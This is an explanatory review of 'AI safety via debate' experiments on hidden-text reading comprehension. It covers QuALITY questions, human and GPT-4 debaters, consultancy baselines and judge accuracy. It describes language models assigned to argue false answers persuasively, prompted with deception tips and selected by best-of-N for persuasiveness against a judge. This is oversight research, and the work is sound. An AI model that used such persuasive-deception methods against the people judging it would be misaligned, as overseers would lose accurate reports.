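# Debate experiments on reading comprehension in which the judge cannot see the text

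## How a hidden-text debate works and what it is compared with

In a hidden-text debate, two debaters read a short story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. A judge who cannot read the story then picks the answer. Each debater and the judge may be a person or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). Several research groups ran such experiments in 2023 and 2024. They measured judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and compared it with the accuracy of judges who had no help or had help from a single adviser of unknown honesty.

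The hidden story stands in for knowledge that an AI system has and the people judging its answers lack. Developers train AI systems to produce answers that people rate highly, which works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a system knows much more than its raters, an answer that merely sounds right can earn the same rating as one that is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as supervising experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for ways a weaker supervisor can check the work of a more capable system.

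### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses. A developer would have a system play this game repeatedly against copies of itself and reward it for winning.

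The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as their central claim. If that is true, a false statement is a bad move, because the opponent has a reason to expose it and knows enough to do so, and a system trained to win should become more honest. If it is false, the same training could produce a better liar. Irving and colleagues did not claim to have proved the assumption, and called it an empirical matter whose answer could vary between settings.

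In one illustration, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a point the judge can settle, without either player listing every merit of the two places. If both players are strong, the result on that line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

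The formal argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Let H be a judge who can only make checks whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. If one system offers a statement x and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can answer with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?", which include harder problems. Each further exchange extends the question in the same way. With polynomially many exchanges and perfect play, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

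Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. Alice states how many primes there are up to a very large number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves is also wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge does some addition and subtraction but never has to count the primes.

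However, perfect play can require a lot of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Neither result addresses whether real people or language models can judge an argument in ordinary prose.

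Testing that was difficult in 2018 because few AI systems were more capable than the people who would judge them. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that a gap in knowledge stands in for a gap in ability. They tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program that acted as judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels that the debaters chose, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest side had to commit to one false digit in advance. When it did not have to commit, and the judge chose among all ten digits, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

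The later experiments also kept the original condition that whatever the debaters reveal must be genuine, since two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. In the story experiments, verified quotes meet this condition because a program or interface confirms that each passage appears word for word in the story.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two systems choose what to argue for and may agree, so neither has to lie. In the story experiments, the researchers instead assign the answers, and one debater always gets the wrong one.

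### The stories and the questions

Most of the questions come from *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. It has 6,737 questions on 381 texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words each. Freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. They earned bonuses for questions that were difficult but had one clear answer.

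Two groups of readers then tried the questions. For each question, five people read the question and the answers, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had 5 more seconds to choose once the text had disappeared. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit. Questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into a subset named HARD, which contains about half of all the questions. New readers with unlimited time, voting in groups of three on a sample of the texts, got 89.1% of the HARD questions right.

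This filter removes questions that a quick word search would answer, but answering a HARD question does not always require the whole story. In 81.3% of their ratings of HARD questions, untimed readers said the question needed at least a long paragraph or two of the text, but in only 26.1% did they say it needed a third of the text or more. A judge who sees only short quotes may therefore see most of the relevant text for some questions and much less of it for others.

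Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, filtered the questions further. They kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly and rated it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the timed readers had answered it correctly. They also cut the four answers to two, as the other groups did, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debate sets the correct answer against the best distractor, which is the wrong answer the untimed readers had marked as most plausible, though they agreed only weakly with each other about which one that was.

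Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used only the science fiction from QuALITY, which also contains other fiction and magazine articles. The science fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, and most of it dates from the 1950s to the 1970s. A judge might guess from general knowledge what a magazine article says about unemployment, but not what happened on an invented planet, and few people today have read the stories. The choice seems to have worked, since in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues give a further reason that applies to language models. Models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a falsehood, but they do so less when debating a long story, because it has enough quotable material for either side.

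### One debate, step by step

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes an abridged debate on the question "Why is the family travelling together?" Debater A has to argue that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and Debater B that they are travelling to make money. The debaters are copies of the same language model, and both have the full story. The judge, another model, has the question and the two answers but cannot see the story.

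The debaters write their opening speeches at the same time, so neither can see the other's. Debater A quotes a character named Reba, who expects to have "a good-sized community built up" and talks about having as many babies as they like. Debater B quotes Grampa, the head of the family, who boasts that he made a hundred million dollars while the rest of them wait for him to die.

Each debater now reads the other's opening and writes a second speech. A argues that Grampa's remark about money is a personal grievance and doesn't show what the family as a whole is trying to do. B replies that Reba was talking about having children and that nothing in the story suggests a religious motive. B also adds a new quote, Grampa's complaint about the "'23 models", as evidence that the family regrets a commercial purchase.

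A program marks the quotes that match the story. The judge then receives the four speeches in one transcript, with the two debaters in random order. The judge names a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. The experimenters count the verdict as correct if the judge gave the correct answer a probability above 50%.

This debate is hard to judge because both sides have real quotes but disagree about what they mean, and that depends on pages the judge will never read. The story is probably James E. Gunn's *The Gravity Business* (1956). If so, money looks like the better answer, because in Project Gutenberg's summary the family lands on a planet hoping to extract valuable heavy metals. A sentence saying this would have helped the judge more than either of the opening quotes.

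Other groups use different formats. Khan and colleagues run three rounds, while Michael and colleagues let the judge question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

### Consultancy and the two baselines

Debate accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser, the consultant, has read the story and argues for one answer, which the experimenters make the correct one exactly half of the time. The judge knows this. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which a person also hears from only one expert, whose answers may be wrong.

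Because the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, a judge who always trusts or always distrusts the consultant scores 50%. To do better, the judge has to notice when a case is weak. Arnesen and colleagues tell their judge to treat an answer as probably wrong if a consultant with the correct answer would have had stronger arguments. Two debaters can say twice as much as one consultant, which could distort the comparison, so Michael and colleagues double the consultant's allowance, and Khan and colleagues allow a consultant 300 words per speech and a debater 150. Whether consultancy is a fair comparison for debate is disputed, because its judge hears a case for only one of the answers.

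Two further conditions provide a baseline and a ceiling for the judge's performance. In the no-text baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. This also shows whether the judge already knows the stories, a real possibility with a language model, whose training data may have included Project Gutenberg's texts. In the full-text ceiling, the judge reads the story before answering.

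If debate beats the no-text baseline, the transcripts helped the judge more than they harmed, but a single honest summary of the story would also do that. Beating consultancy is stronger evidence that debate itself helps. A consultant can quote the story too, so the extra accuracy has to come from something the second debater adds. A judge who reached the full-text ceiling would have lost no accuracy by not reading the story.

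Khan and colleagues combine the two ends into one number, the share of the gap that a protocol recovers:

share recovered = (protocol − no-text) / (full-text − no-text)

With a language model as judge, accuracy was 48% with no text, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore recovers (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 62%, of the gap between no text and full text. The paper reports about 60%, on a set of 400 questions. Consultancy, at 54% accuracy, recovers 6 / 44.5, or about 13%.

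The share of the gap that debate recovers depends heavily on the ceiling, which Khan and colleagues did not measure for human judges. They instead use the 89% that Pang and colleagues report for HARD questions, and note that the true figure is probably higher for their stricter selection of questions. Their human judges scored 60% with no transcript and 88% with debate. Debate therefore recovers 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%.

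Four things could produce a gain like this, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell them apart. The first is access to the text. The judge starts with nothing, so almost any information from the story helps. If this explains the gain, it should shrink or vanish when the judge can read what the debaters read. The second, a narrower version of the first, is trust in verified quotes. The judge may ignore most of the argument and rely on the few sentences that are certain to be in the story. But consultants also supply text and verified quotes, so these two explanations fit a gain over the no-text baseline better than a gain over consultancy.

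Adding an opponent lets the judge compare the best evidence for missionaries with the best evidence for money, even if the debaters never read each other's speeches. The last possible benefit of debate is rebuttal, in which one debater shows the judge what is wrong with the other's claim. Irving and colleagues were counting on this mechanism. If rebuttal helps judges, they should become less accurate when the debaters give only their opening speeches.

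## Experiments with human debaters

A group at New York University ran the first two debate experiments on QuALITY questions in 2022 and found no benefit. In both, the judge could look through the story for a limited time. In 2023, the group hid the story from the judge completely, let the debates run longer, and got a positive result. People wrote all the arguments in 2022 and most of them in 2023, because the language models of the time argued poorly about a 5,000-word text.

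### Two null results in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers. A writer read the story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotes. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they convinced of a correct answer and 50 cents for each they convinced of a wrong one, which is harder to defend. The writers did not reply to each other, so the judge saw one independent argument for each answer.

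The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read the question and the answers with no time limit, then started a 90-second timer, during which they could see the whole story, the arguments and the quotes. Clicking on a quote took the judge to its place in the story. For comparison, the same workers judged other questions with the story and quotes but no arguments, and others with only the story.

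The wrong answer was always one that had tempted QuALITY's earlier readers, either those with a time limit, those without one, or both. Accuracy differed a little between these groups of questions:

| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
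| Untimed only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotes raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues interpreted as no clear effect. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, in some cases after finding them too misleading. Judges who distrusted the arguments were as accurate as the rest. A longer time limit would probably have made little difference, since accuracy in a pilot hardly varied between limits of 60 and 120 seconds.

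In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) took this as a very slight sign that debate is difficult to use in practice, and planned to let the debaters rebut each other next. Christiano, who had helped write the 2018 proposal, commented under the post that debates with several turns could probably handle these questions, and that a failure would be significant news about debate or human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had run debates about a short story, was less hopeful. Barnes wrote that when a question depends on an implied meaning, debaters often don't know what in the text made them believe it, so they can't put it into an argument.

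Later that year Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added one round of rebuttal. Ten new writers wrote counter-arguments to the arguments from the first study. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers who had done a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes per judgment with the story open. They answered after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain.

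The rebuttals did not help. Judges' second answers were correct 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time when they saw quotes without arguments, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% when they saw arguments and counter-arguments. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges then abstained on about a fifth of the questions, and their error rate was nearly the same without arguments (13.7%) as with them (13.3%). The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either set of bonuses.

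Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and the averages for each type were between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The questions may be a bigger problem. Some have an answer that the text plainly contradicts, and the writer who had to defend it lied or quoted out of context. Others ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer can make a fair case for either answer. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these interpretive questions make reading comprehension especially hard to debate.

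### The 2023 design

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, so judges could not use information from an earlier debate about it.

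The judge first gives each answer a probability. The debaters then write their opening speeches simultaneously, and the judge sees them only when both are finished, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would be a clue. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B write in turn until the judge ends the debate. Each debater has 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be verified quotes. The stories average 27,700 characters, so the two debaters can quote at most 1.8% of a typical story in one round. Judges can ask questions, request a particular passage or explain what is bothering them, and the debaters see the judge's current probabilities.

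Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, under the rule

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who answers 50% straight away scores −1.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure of one answer. Leaving aside the penalty for earlier rounds, the expected score for stopping is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. If the judge expects one more round to leave them 95% sure, the expected score is −0.29, or −0.34 after the 0.05 penalty for the extra round, so continuing is worthwhile. It would still be just worthwhile if the judge expected to reach 92%, but not 91%. Judges also maximize their expected score by reporting their true confidence. A judge who is 70% sure can expect −0.88 for reporting 70% and −1.35 for reporting 95%.

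The penalty gives judges a reason to stop once they are learning little. Bowman (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that without some limit, the debaters would end up quoting the entire story. The judge could then ignore the debate and just read. The debaters' score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to their answer. Their score has no length penalty, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise try to lose quickly.

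### Accuracy, length and calibration

The experiment produced 413 debates and consultancies, all judged by people. In some, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
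| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The main result is the 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). With so few sessions, the size of the benefit is very uncertain and could be anywhere from barely above zero to about 20 points.

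To estimate how accurate judges could be with the full text, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters after each debate whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it arguable about 10% of the time and wrong about 3%, which puts the ceiling at roughly 92.5%. Since nearly all judges started close to 50% and debate brought their accuracy to 84%, debate recovered about (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Consultancy recovered about 56%.

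Debate transcripts were also 68% as long as consultancy transcripts, and debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did.

The average scores are less impressive than the accuracies. Human debate was the only setting in which judges beat the −1 they could have had by answering 50% at the start. The length penalty explains little of this, since adding back 0.05 for each of four rounds raises the human consultancy average only to about −1.04. Judges of consultancies were right three times out of four, but they lost the benefit because some of their mistakes were very confident. A judge who gives the correct answer a 5% chance loses 4.3 points on a single question.

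Calibration error, the average gap between how sure judges say they are and how often they are right, was smallest in human debate. When judges were less than 90% confident, they tended to be too cautious in human debates and too sure of themselves in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. Even in human debate, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Bowman found this somewhat worrying, because the participants had practised for several hours a week over several months and still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. An overseer can set aside questions on which the judge is unsure, but doing so would not catch these confident mistakes.

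Accuracy varied a lot between judges. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This suggests that training could make judges more accurate, although picking the best judges afterwards will always make them look somewhat better than they are.

In human consultancy, dishonest consultants fooled the judge only 40% of the time, even though they were the judge's only source of information. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so a consultant who evades questions makes that answer look weak. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if honest and dishonest consultants were about equally common, judges were right in nearly 90% of sessions with an honest one.

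### One question in two formats

Michael and colleagues print a debate and a consultancy on the same question, chosen to show how the two differ. In the story *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge must decide whether he wanted to use them as scapegoats, which is the correct answer, or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The best evidence for the wrong answer is his remark to the buyers: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

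After the opening speeches, the judge leaned 70% towards the wrong answer. The honest debater explained that Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, later leaves it in a stolen car, and quoted the passages where he leaves it and where the car is found. The debater also pointed out that all this comes after the remark about the United States. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the correct answer.

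The consultant in the other session argued for the wrong answer and relied on the same remark. The judge was suspicious, asked what evidence an opponent would use, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant admitted that the Cubans are arrested but never mentioned the planted invoice. After 11 speeches the judge gave up and assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer.

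### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers reviewed every wrong judgment in the two human conditions, about 25 in each, and noted the causes, often more than one per session. The most common cause in consultancy was the judge's failure to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which occurred in 52% of the errors.

Errors in debate had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Judges also stopped too soon. In 25% of the errors they ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other, and in another 8% they did so immediately after changing their mind.

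Michael and colleagues conclude that debate has more room to improve than consultancy. They argue that a rule could make judges wait one more round, and that a more skilled honest debater would miss less evidence, whereas a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide it better. This is plausible but one-sided because, as they acknowledge, dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. They also admit that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have beaten the judge. The percentages are rough, since one session changes them by 4 points.

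### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of people. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. The difference between these figures is not significant, and neither differs significantly from the results with people.

GPT-4 debated badly. On a five-point scale, judges gave it 1.6 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters, and they also rated its evidence lower. It often repeated quotes. In its debate about *The Cool War*, both copies of the model quoted the remark about the United States in each of the first four rounds, after which the judge's confidence was still 50%.

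GPT-4 was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie can be sure the consultant is wrong, while a judge who never catches an honest consultant lying is still left in some doubt. Participants learned to exploit GPT-4's poor lying. One of their tips was to ask for a summary of the whole story, which might reveal the correct answer even when the model was arguing against it. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, so these sessions show little about how judges would cope with a system that deceives well.

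Replacing GPT-4 with human debaters raised accuracy in debate by 6 points and lowered it in consultancy by 6. The researchers take this as evidence that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. But neither change is statistically significant, and two kinds of debater are too few to establish a trend. Later studies tested the idea with language models optimised to persuade.

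### Weaknesses of the comparison

The researchers did not randomly assign sessions to all four conditions over the same period. They began collecting human debates in February 2023, devised consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, while some participants left and others joined. This could bias the comparison in either direction. By the summer the judges had months of judging experience, which should have helped them in consultancies. But that experience came from debates, and they were still learning how to question a consultant.

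The sessions were not independent, because the same 19 people judged all of them, many sessions shared a story, and some shared a question. Treating them as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. Michael and colleagues found little sign that outcomes depended on the story or the question. When they allowed for differences between judges, the gap between human debate and human consultancy remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). Six of the participants had also helped to run the study, and the judges necessarily knew which format they were judging.

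### Why the results changed between 2022 and 2023

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments made different comparisons. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotes, and did not include consultancy. The 2023 experiments tested whether two debaters help more than one consultant, without a condition in which judges saw the quotes but not the arguments. If the single-turn study had compared its full debate condition only with the story-only condition, debate would have come out ahead by 1 to 5 points.

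Michael and colleagues think the length of the debates mattered. Their debaters could never be sure of having the last word, so an opponent might answer any lie, whereas the 2022 debates had at most one rebuttal. The errors judges made by stopping after one round fit this explanation, but other evidence does not. Adding a rebuttal in the two-turn study made no difference, and Arnesen and colleagues, who also hid the story, found their judge equally accurate after one turn and after two.

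Interaction between the judge and debaters may also help explain why the 2022 and 2023 results differ. In pilot debates without questions from the judge, Michael and colleagues noticed that judges stayed confused about basic points and debaters kept repeating the same arguments, but they did not measure the effect on accuracy. The judge used by Arnesen and colleagues only read a finished transcript and still did better with debate than with consultancy, so judges can benefit from debate without asking questions. Khan and colleagues ran debates both with and without questions from the judge, which tests the effect of interaction more directly than comparing the 2022 and 2023 results.

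The hidden story is the most convincing of the three explanations. A judge with the story open can skim it or search it for a keyword, and has good reason to trust what they find more than an argument that may be a lie. Judges in the two-turn study had five minutes with the story. Michael and colleagues write that judges in both earlier studies had 90 seconds, so the contrast with 2023 is even greater than their account suggests. A judge who can't open the story has to rely on the debaters. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes.

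Comparing the 2022 and 2023 results does not isolate the effect of hiding the story, because the participants also changed. Experienced competitive debaters replaced freelance writers, and the judges attended feedback sessions and discussed their mistakes for months. Either change could have raised accuracy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also link the earlier successes to hidden text, but their human judges improved even though no text was hidden. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns each and no questions from the judge. Non-expert judges improved from 41.3% accuracy before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges who read debates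 had more room to improve, because they started 10 points lower and below chance. They also had no story to search while they read. Debate may therefore help people whenever they cannot easily check the answer themselves, as when a text is hidden from them.

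## Experiments with prompted language models as debaters

In the 2023 experiments, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 argued. A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate with GPT-4-Turbo, a newer OpenAI model. They used detailed prompts rather than training the model to debate. They had it draft each argument many times and kept the most persuasive draft. Both people and language models judged the debates.

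### How the models argued

The debaters are two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which write simultaneously in each of three rounds. The prompt tells them to introduce the story and make their case in round one, attack the opponent's argument in round two, and answer the opponent's attack in round three. Without this advice, they often repeated themselves or ignored the opponent, as GPT-4 had done in 2023. Before each speech, a debater writes private notes, including a list of quotes it might use.

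The debater writes 16 drafts of each speech and a program keeps one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, stands in for the judge and reads each draft beside the same dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The program keeps the draft that makes this stand-in most confident in the debater's answer. In one example, the stand-in's confidence was 99.98% and 95.4% for two drafts about a narrator's opinion of a suspected impostor. Both numbers are high because the dummy reply contains no argument, but the program only has to rank the drafts. It never uses the answer key, so it works the same way for honest and dishonest debaters.

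Both debaters get the same prompt. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Such an admission makes the judge's task trivial, and nobody should expect one from a system that is trying to deceive. The researchers therefore chose prompts by how often debaters using them won when arguing both sides, and ignored judge accuracy. Admissions were still hard to prevent, and one small change to the consultant's prompt caused them on an extra 3% of the questions. Some of the accuracy in both debate and consultancy may therefore come from models' reluctance to defend a falsehood.

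### The human judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies data workers, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week they judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept 21 of them, dropping those who agreed least with the other judges and those who explained their decisions poorly. They did not select for accuracy, because someone overseeing a system that knows more than any available expert would have no correct answers to check the judges against. When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was much the same.

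The test used 47 questions, each from a different story, in four conditions. In a static debate, the judge reads a finished transcript. In an interactive debate, the judge can ask questions or make comments between rounds. Consultancy had the same two versions, but in static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo asked the consultant questions on the judge's behalf. The judges made 953 judgements, about 240 per condition. The models wrote new arguments each time, so no two judges read the same transcript. Unlike the judges at New York University, who discussed their mistakes for months, these judges got no feedback after the training week.

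### Accuracy with people and models as judges

| Judge | No text | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |

With human judges, debate beat consultancy by 10 points, the same gap that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. The difference was significant for both static transcripts (p = 0.001) and interactive ones (p = 0.048).

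Static and interactive debates gave identical accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. The identical accuracy makes it unlikely that interaction explains the change from the null results of 2022 to the positive result of 2023. When models asked the questions and judged the debates, interaction slightly reduced accuracy.

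People were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo in every condition, but they started from a higher baseline. Debate added 28 points to the no-text accuracy of both, while consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. On these figures, people are no better than GPT-4-Turbo at learning from a debate, but much better at coping with a single adviser who may be lying. The comparison is rough because the no-text figure for people comes from a different set of questions.

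Individual judges also differed less from each other in debate than in consultancy, where the differences came mostly from sessions with a dishonest consultant, which some judges handled far better than others. In a survey during the preparatory experiments, 12 of the 16 judges who replied said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 3 saw no difference.

It isn't obvious why debate succeeded here after failing with GPT-4 debaters in the earlier study. Best-of-N sampling cannot be the whole explanation. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with human judges before the main test, and in the first, debate beat consultancy using a GPT-4 model without best-of-N. Across the seven experiments and the main test, accuracy in static debates was between 86% and 92%, compared with 78% for the GPT-4 debates at New York University. The prompts may have helped by making the debaters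 respond to each other. The questions were probably also easier to settle, because the stricter filter had removed those on which careful readers disagreed.

### Confidence and pooled judgements

Judges reported how likely each answer was to be correct, in steps of five points between 5% and 95%. Khan and colleagues scored these reports with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better: a judge who gives the correct answer 80% scores 0.04, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64. Scores were better in debate than in consultancy, but this is only partly evidence about calibration, because a Brier score also improves when judges are right more often.

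People judging debates in the later study were underconfident, in that they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. The judges at New York University had been overconfident when they reported more than 90%. The answer form may explain part of the difference. The later study's form capped confidence at 95%, so a judge who was certain and always right would still have counted as underconfident.

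In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were correct. Since 88% of all judgements were correct, the rest must have been correct about 77% of the time. Confidence was therefore a useful guide to accuracy. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence cut-off.

Combining several judgements of the same question helped more. Between four and eight people judged each question in each condition. The best method was to add up the judges' confidence in each answer and choose the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, where 98% is one mistake in 47 questions.

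If five judges were each right 88% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 98.6% of the time. The actual gain was close to this, which suggests that most mistakes were on questions that a debate could settle. Each judge had read a different debate, so pooling their answers could correct for a careless judge or for an honest debater who had argued badly. Khan and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. An overseer would need several debates and several judges per question to get this accuracy.

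Pooling also helped the model judge, but only in debate. GPT-4-Turbo judged each transcript several times with some randomness in its answers, and the researchers took the majority verdict. In debate, three votes removed 19% of its mistakes and raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In consultancy, pooling lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. A majority vote removes mistakes that vary from one reading to the next, so in consultancy the same misleading case probably convinced GPT-4-Turbo each time.

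### How much 47 questions can show

The table's figures for the model judge come from the same 47 questions that people judged, so each question is worth about 2 percentage points. The gap between debate and consultancy is about ten questions, which is hard to explain by luck. The gap between consultancy and no text is about three questions, which could easily be luck, so these results don't show that consultancy helped the model. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions with several models as judges, and debate beat consultancy for every judge.

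The 953 human judgements are probably not independent, because about five people judged each question in each condition, and if a question was easy to debate, all five probably got it right. This could make the main result, the 10-point gap, much less certain. If the judgements were completely independent, the gap's standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, would be about 3.4 points, or about a third of the gap. If instead everyone who judged a question in the same condition always agreed, the sample would effectively be 47 questions, the standard error would rise to about 7.7 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

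The truth is between these extremes, and probably nearer the first. Pooling could not have raised accuracy so much if judges of the same question had always agreed. Both conditions also used the same questions, so the comparison depends less on which questions were chosen. The static result should stay significant even with moderate dependence between judgements, but the interactive result, at p = 0.048, would stay significant only if there were almost none.

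The earlier experiments are better evidence than either p-value. Six of the seven compared debate with consultancy, and debate won in all six. Together with the main test, the seven experiments produced 3,315 judgements on 191 questions, with similar overall results. The researchers kept changing the models, the prompts and the length of the arguments, so the experiments were not exact repeats. In the first five, debate transcripts could be longer than consultancy transcripts, but debate still won from the sixth onwards, when both formats had the same total length limit.

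All 191 questions are about science fiction from one dataset, so having more people judge them wouldn't show whether debate would help with a different kind of text.

### Biases of the model judges

Language models are cheap to use as judges, but they have faults that could produce a false result. One is position bias, a tendency to choose the answer in a particular position regardless of the arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias of the judges that Khan and colleagues tested, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as strong as people's. Yet GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the answers, with more than 98% confidence both times.

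To control for this, the researchers had the model judge every transcript twice, with the answers and speeches in opposite orders, and averaged the results. A judge that always chose answer A would then score exactly 50%. Swapping therefore prevents position bias from inflating accuracy, but the model is still biased, and every debate it decides by position counts as half right.

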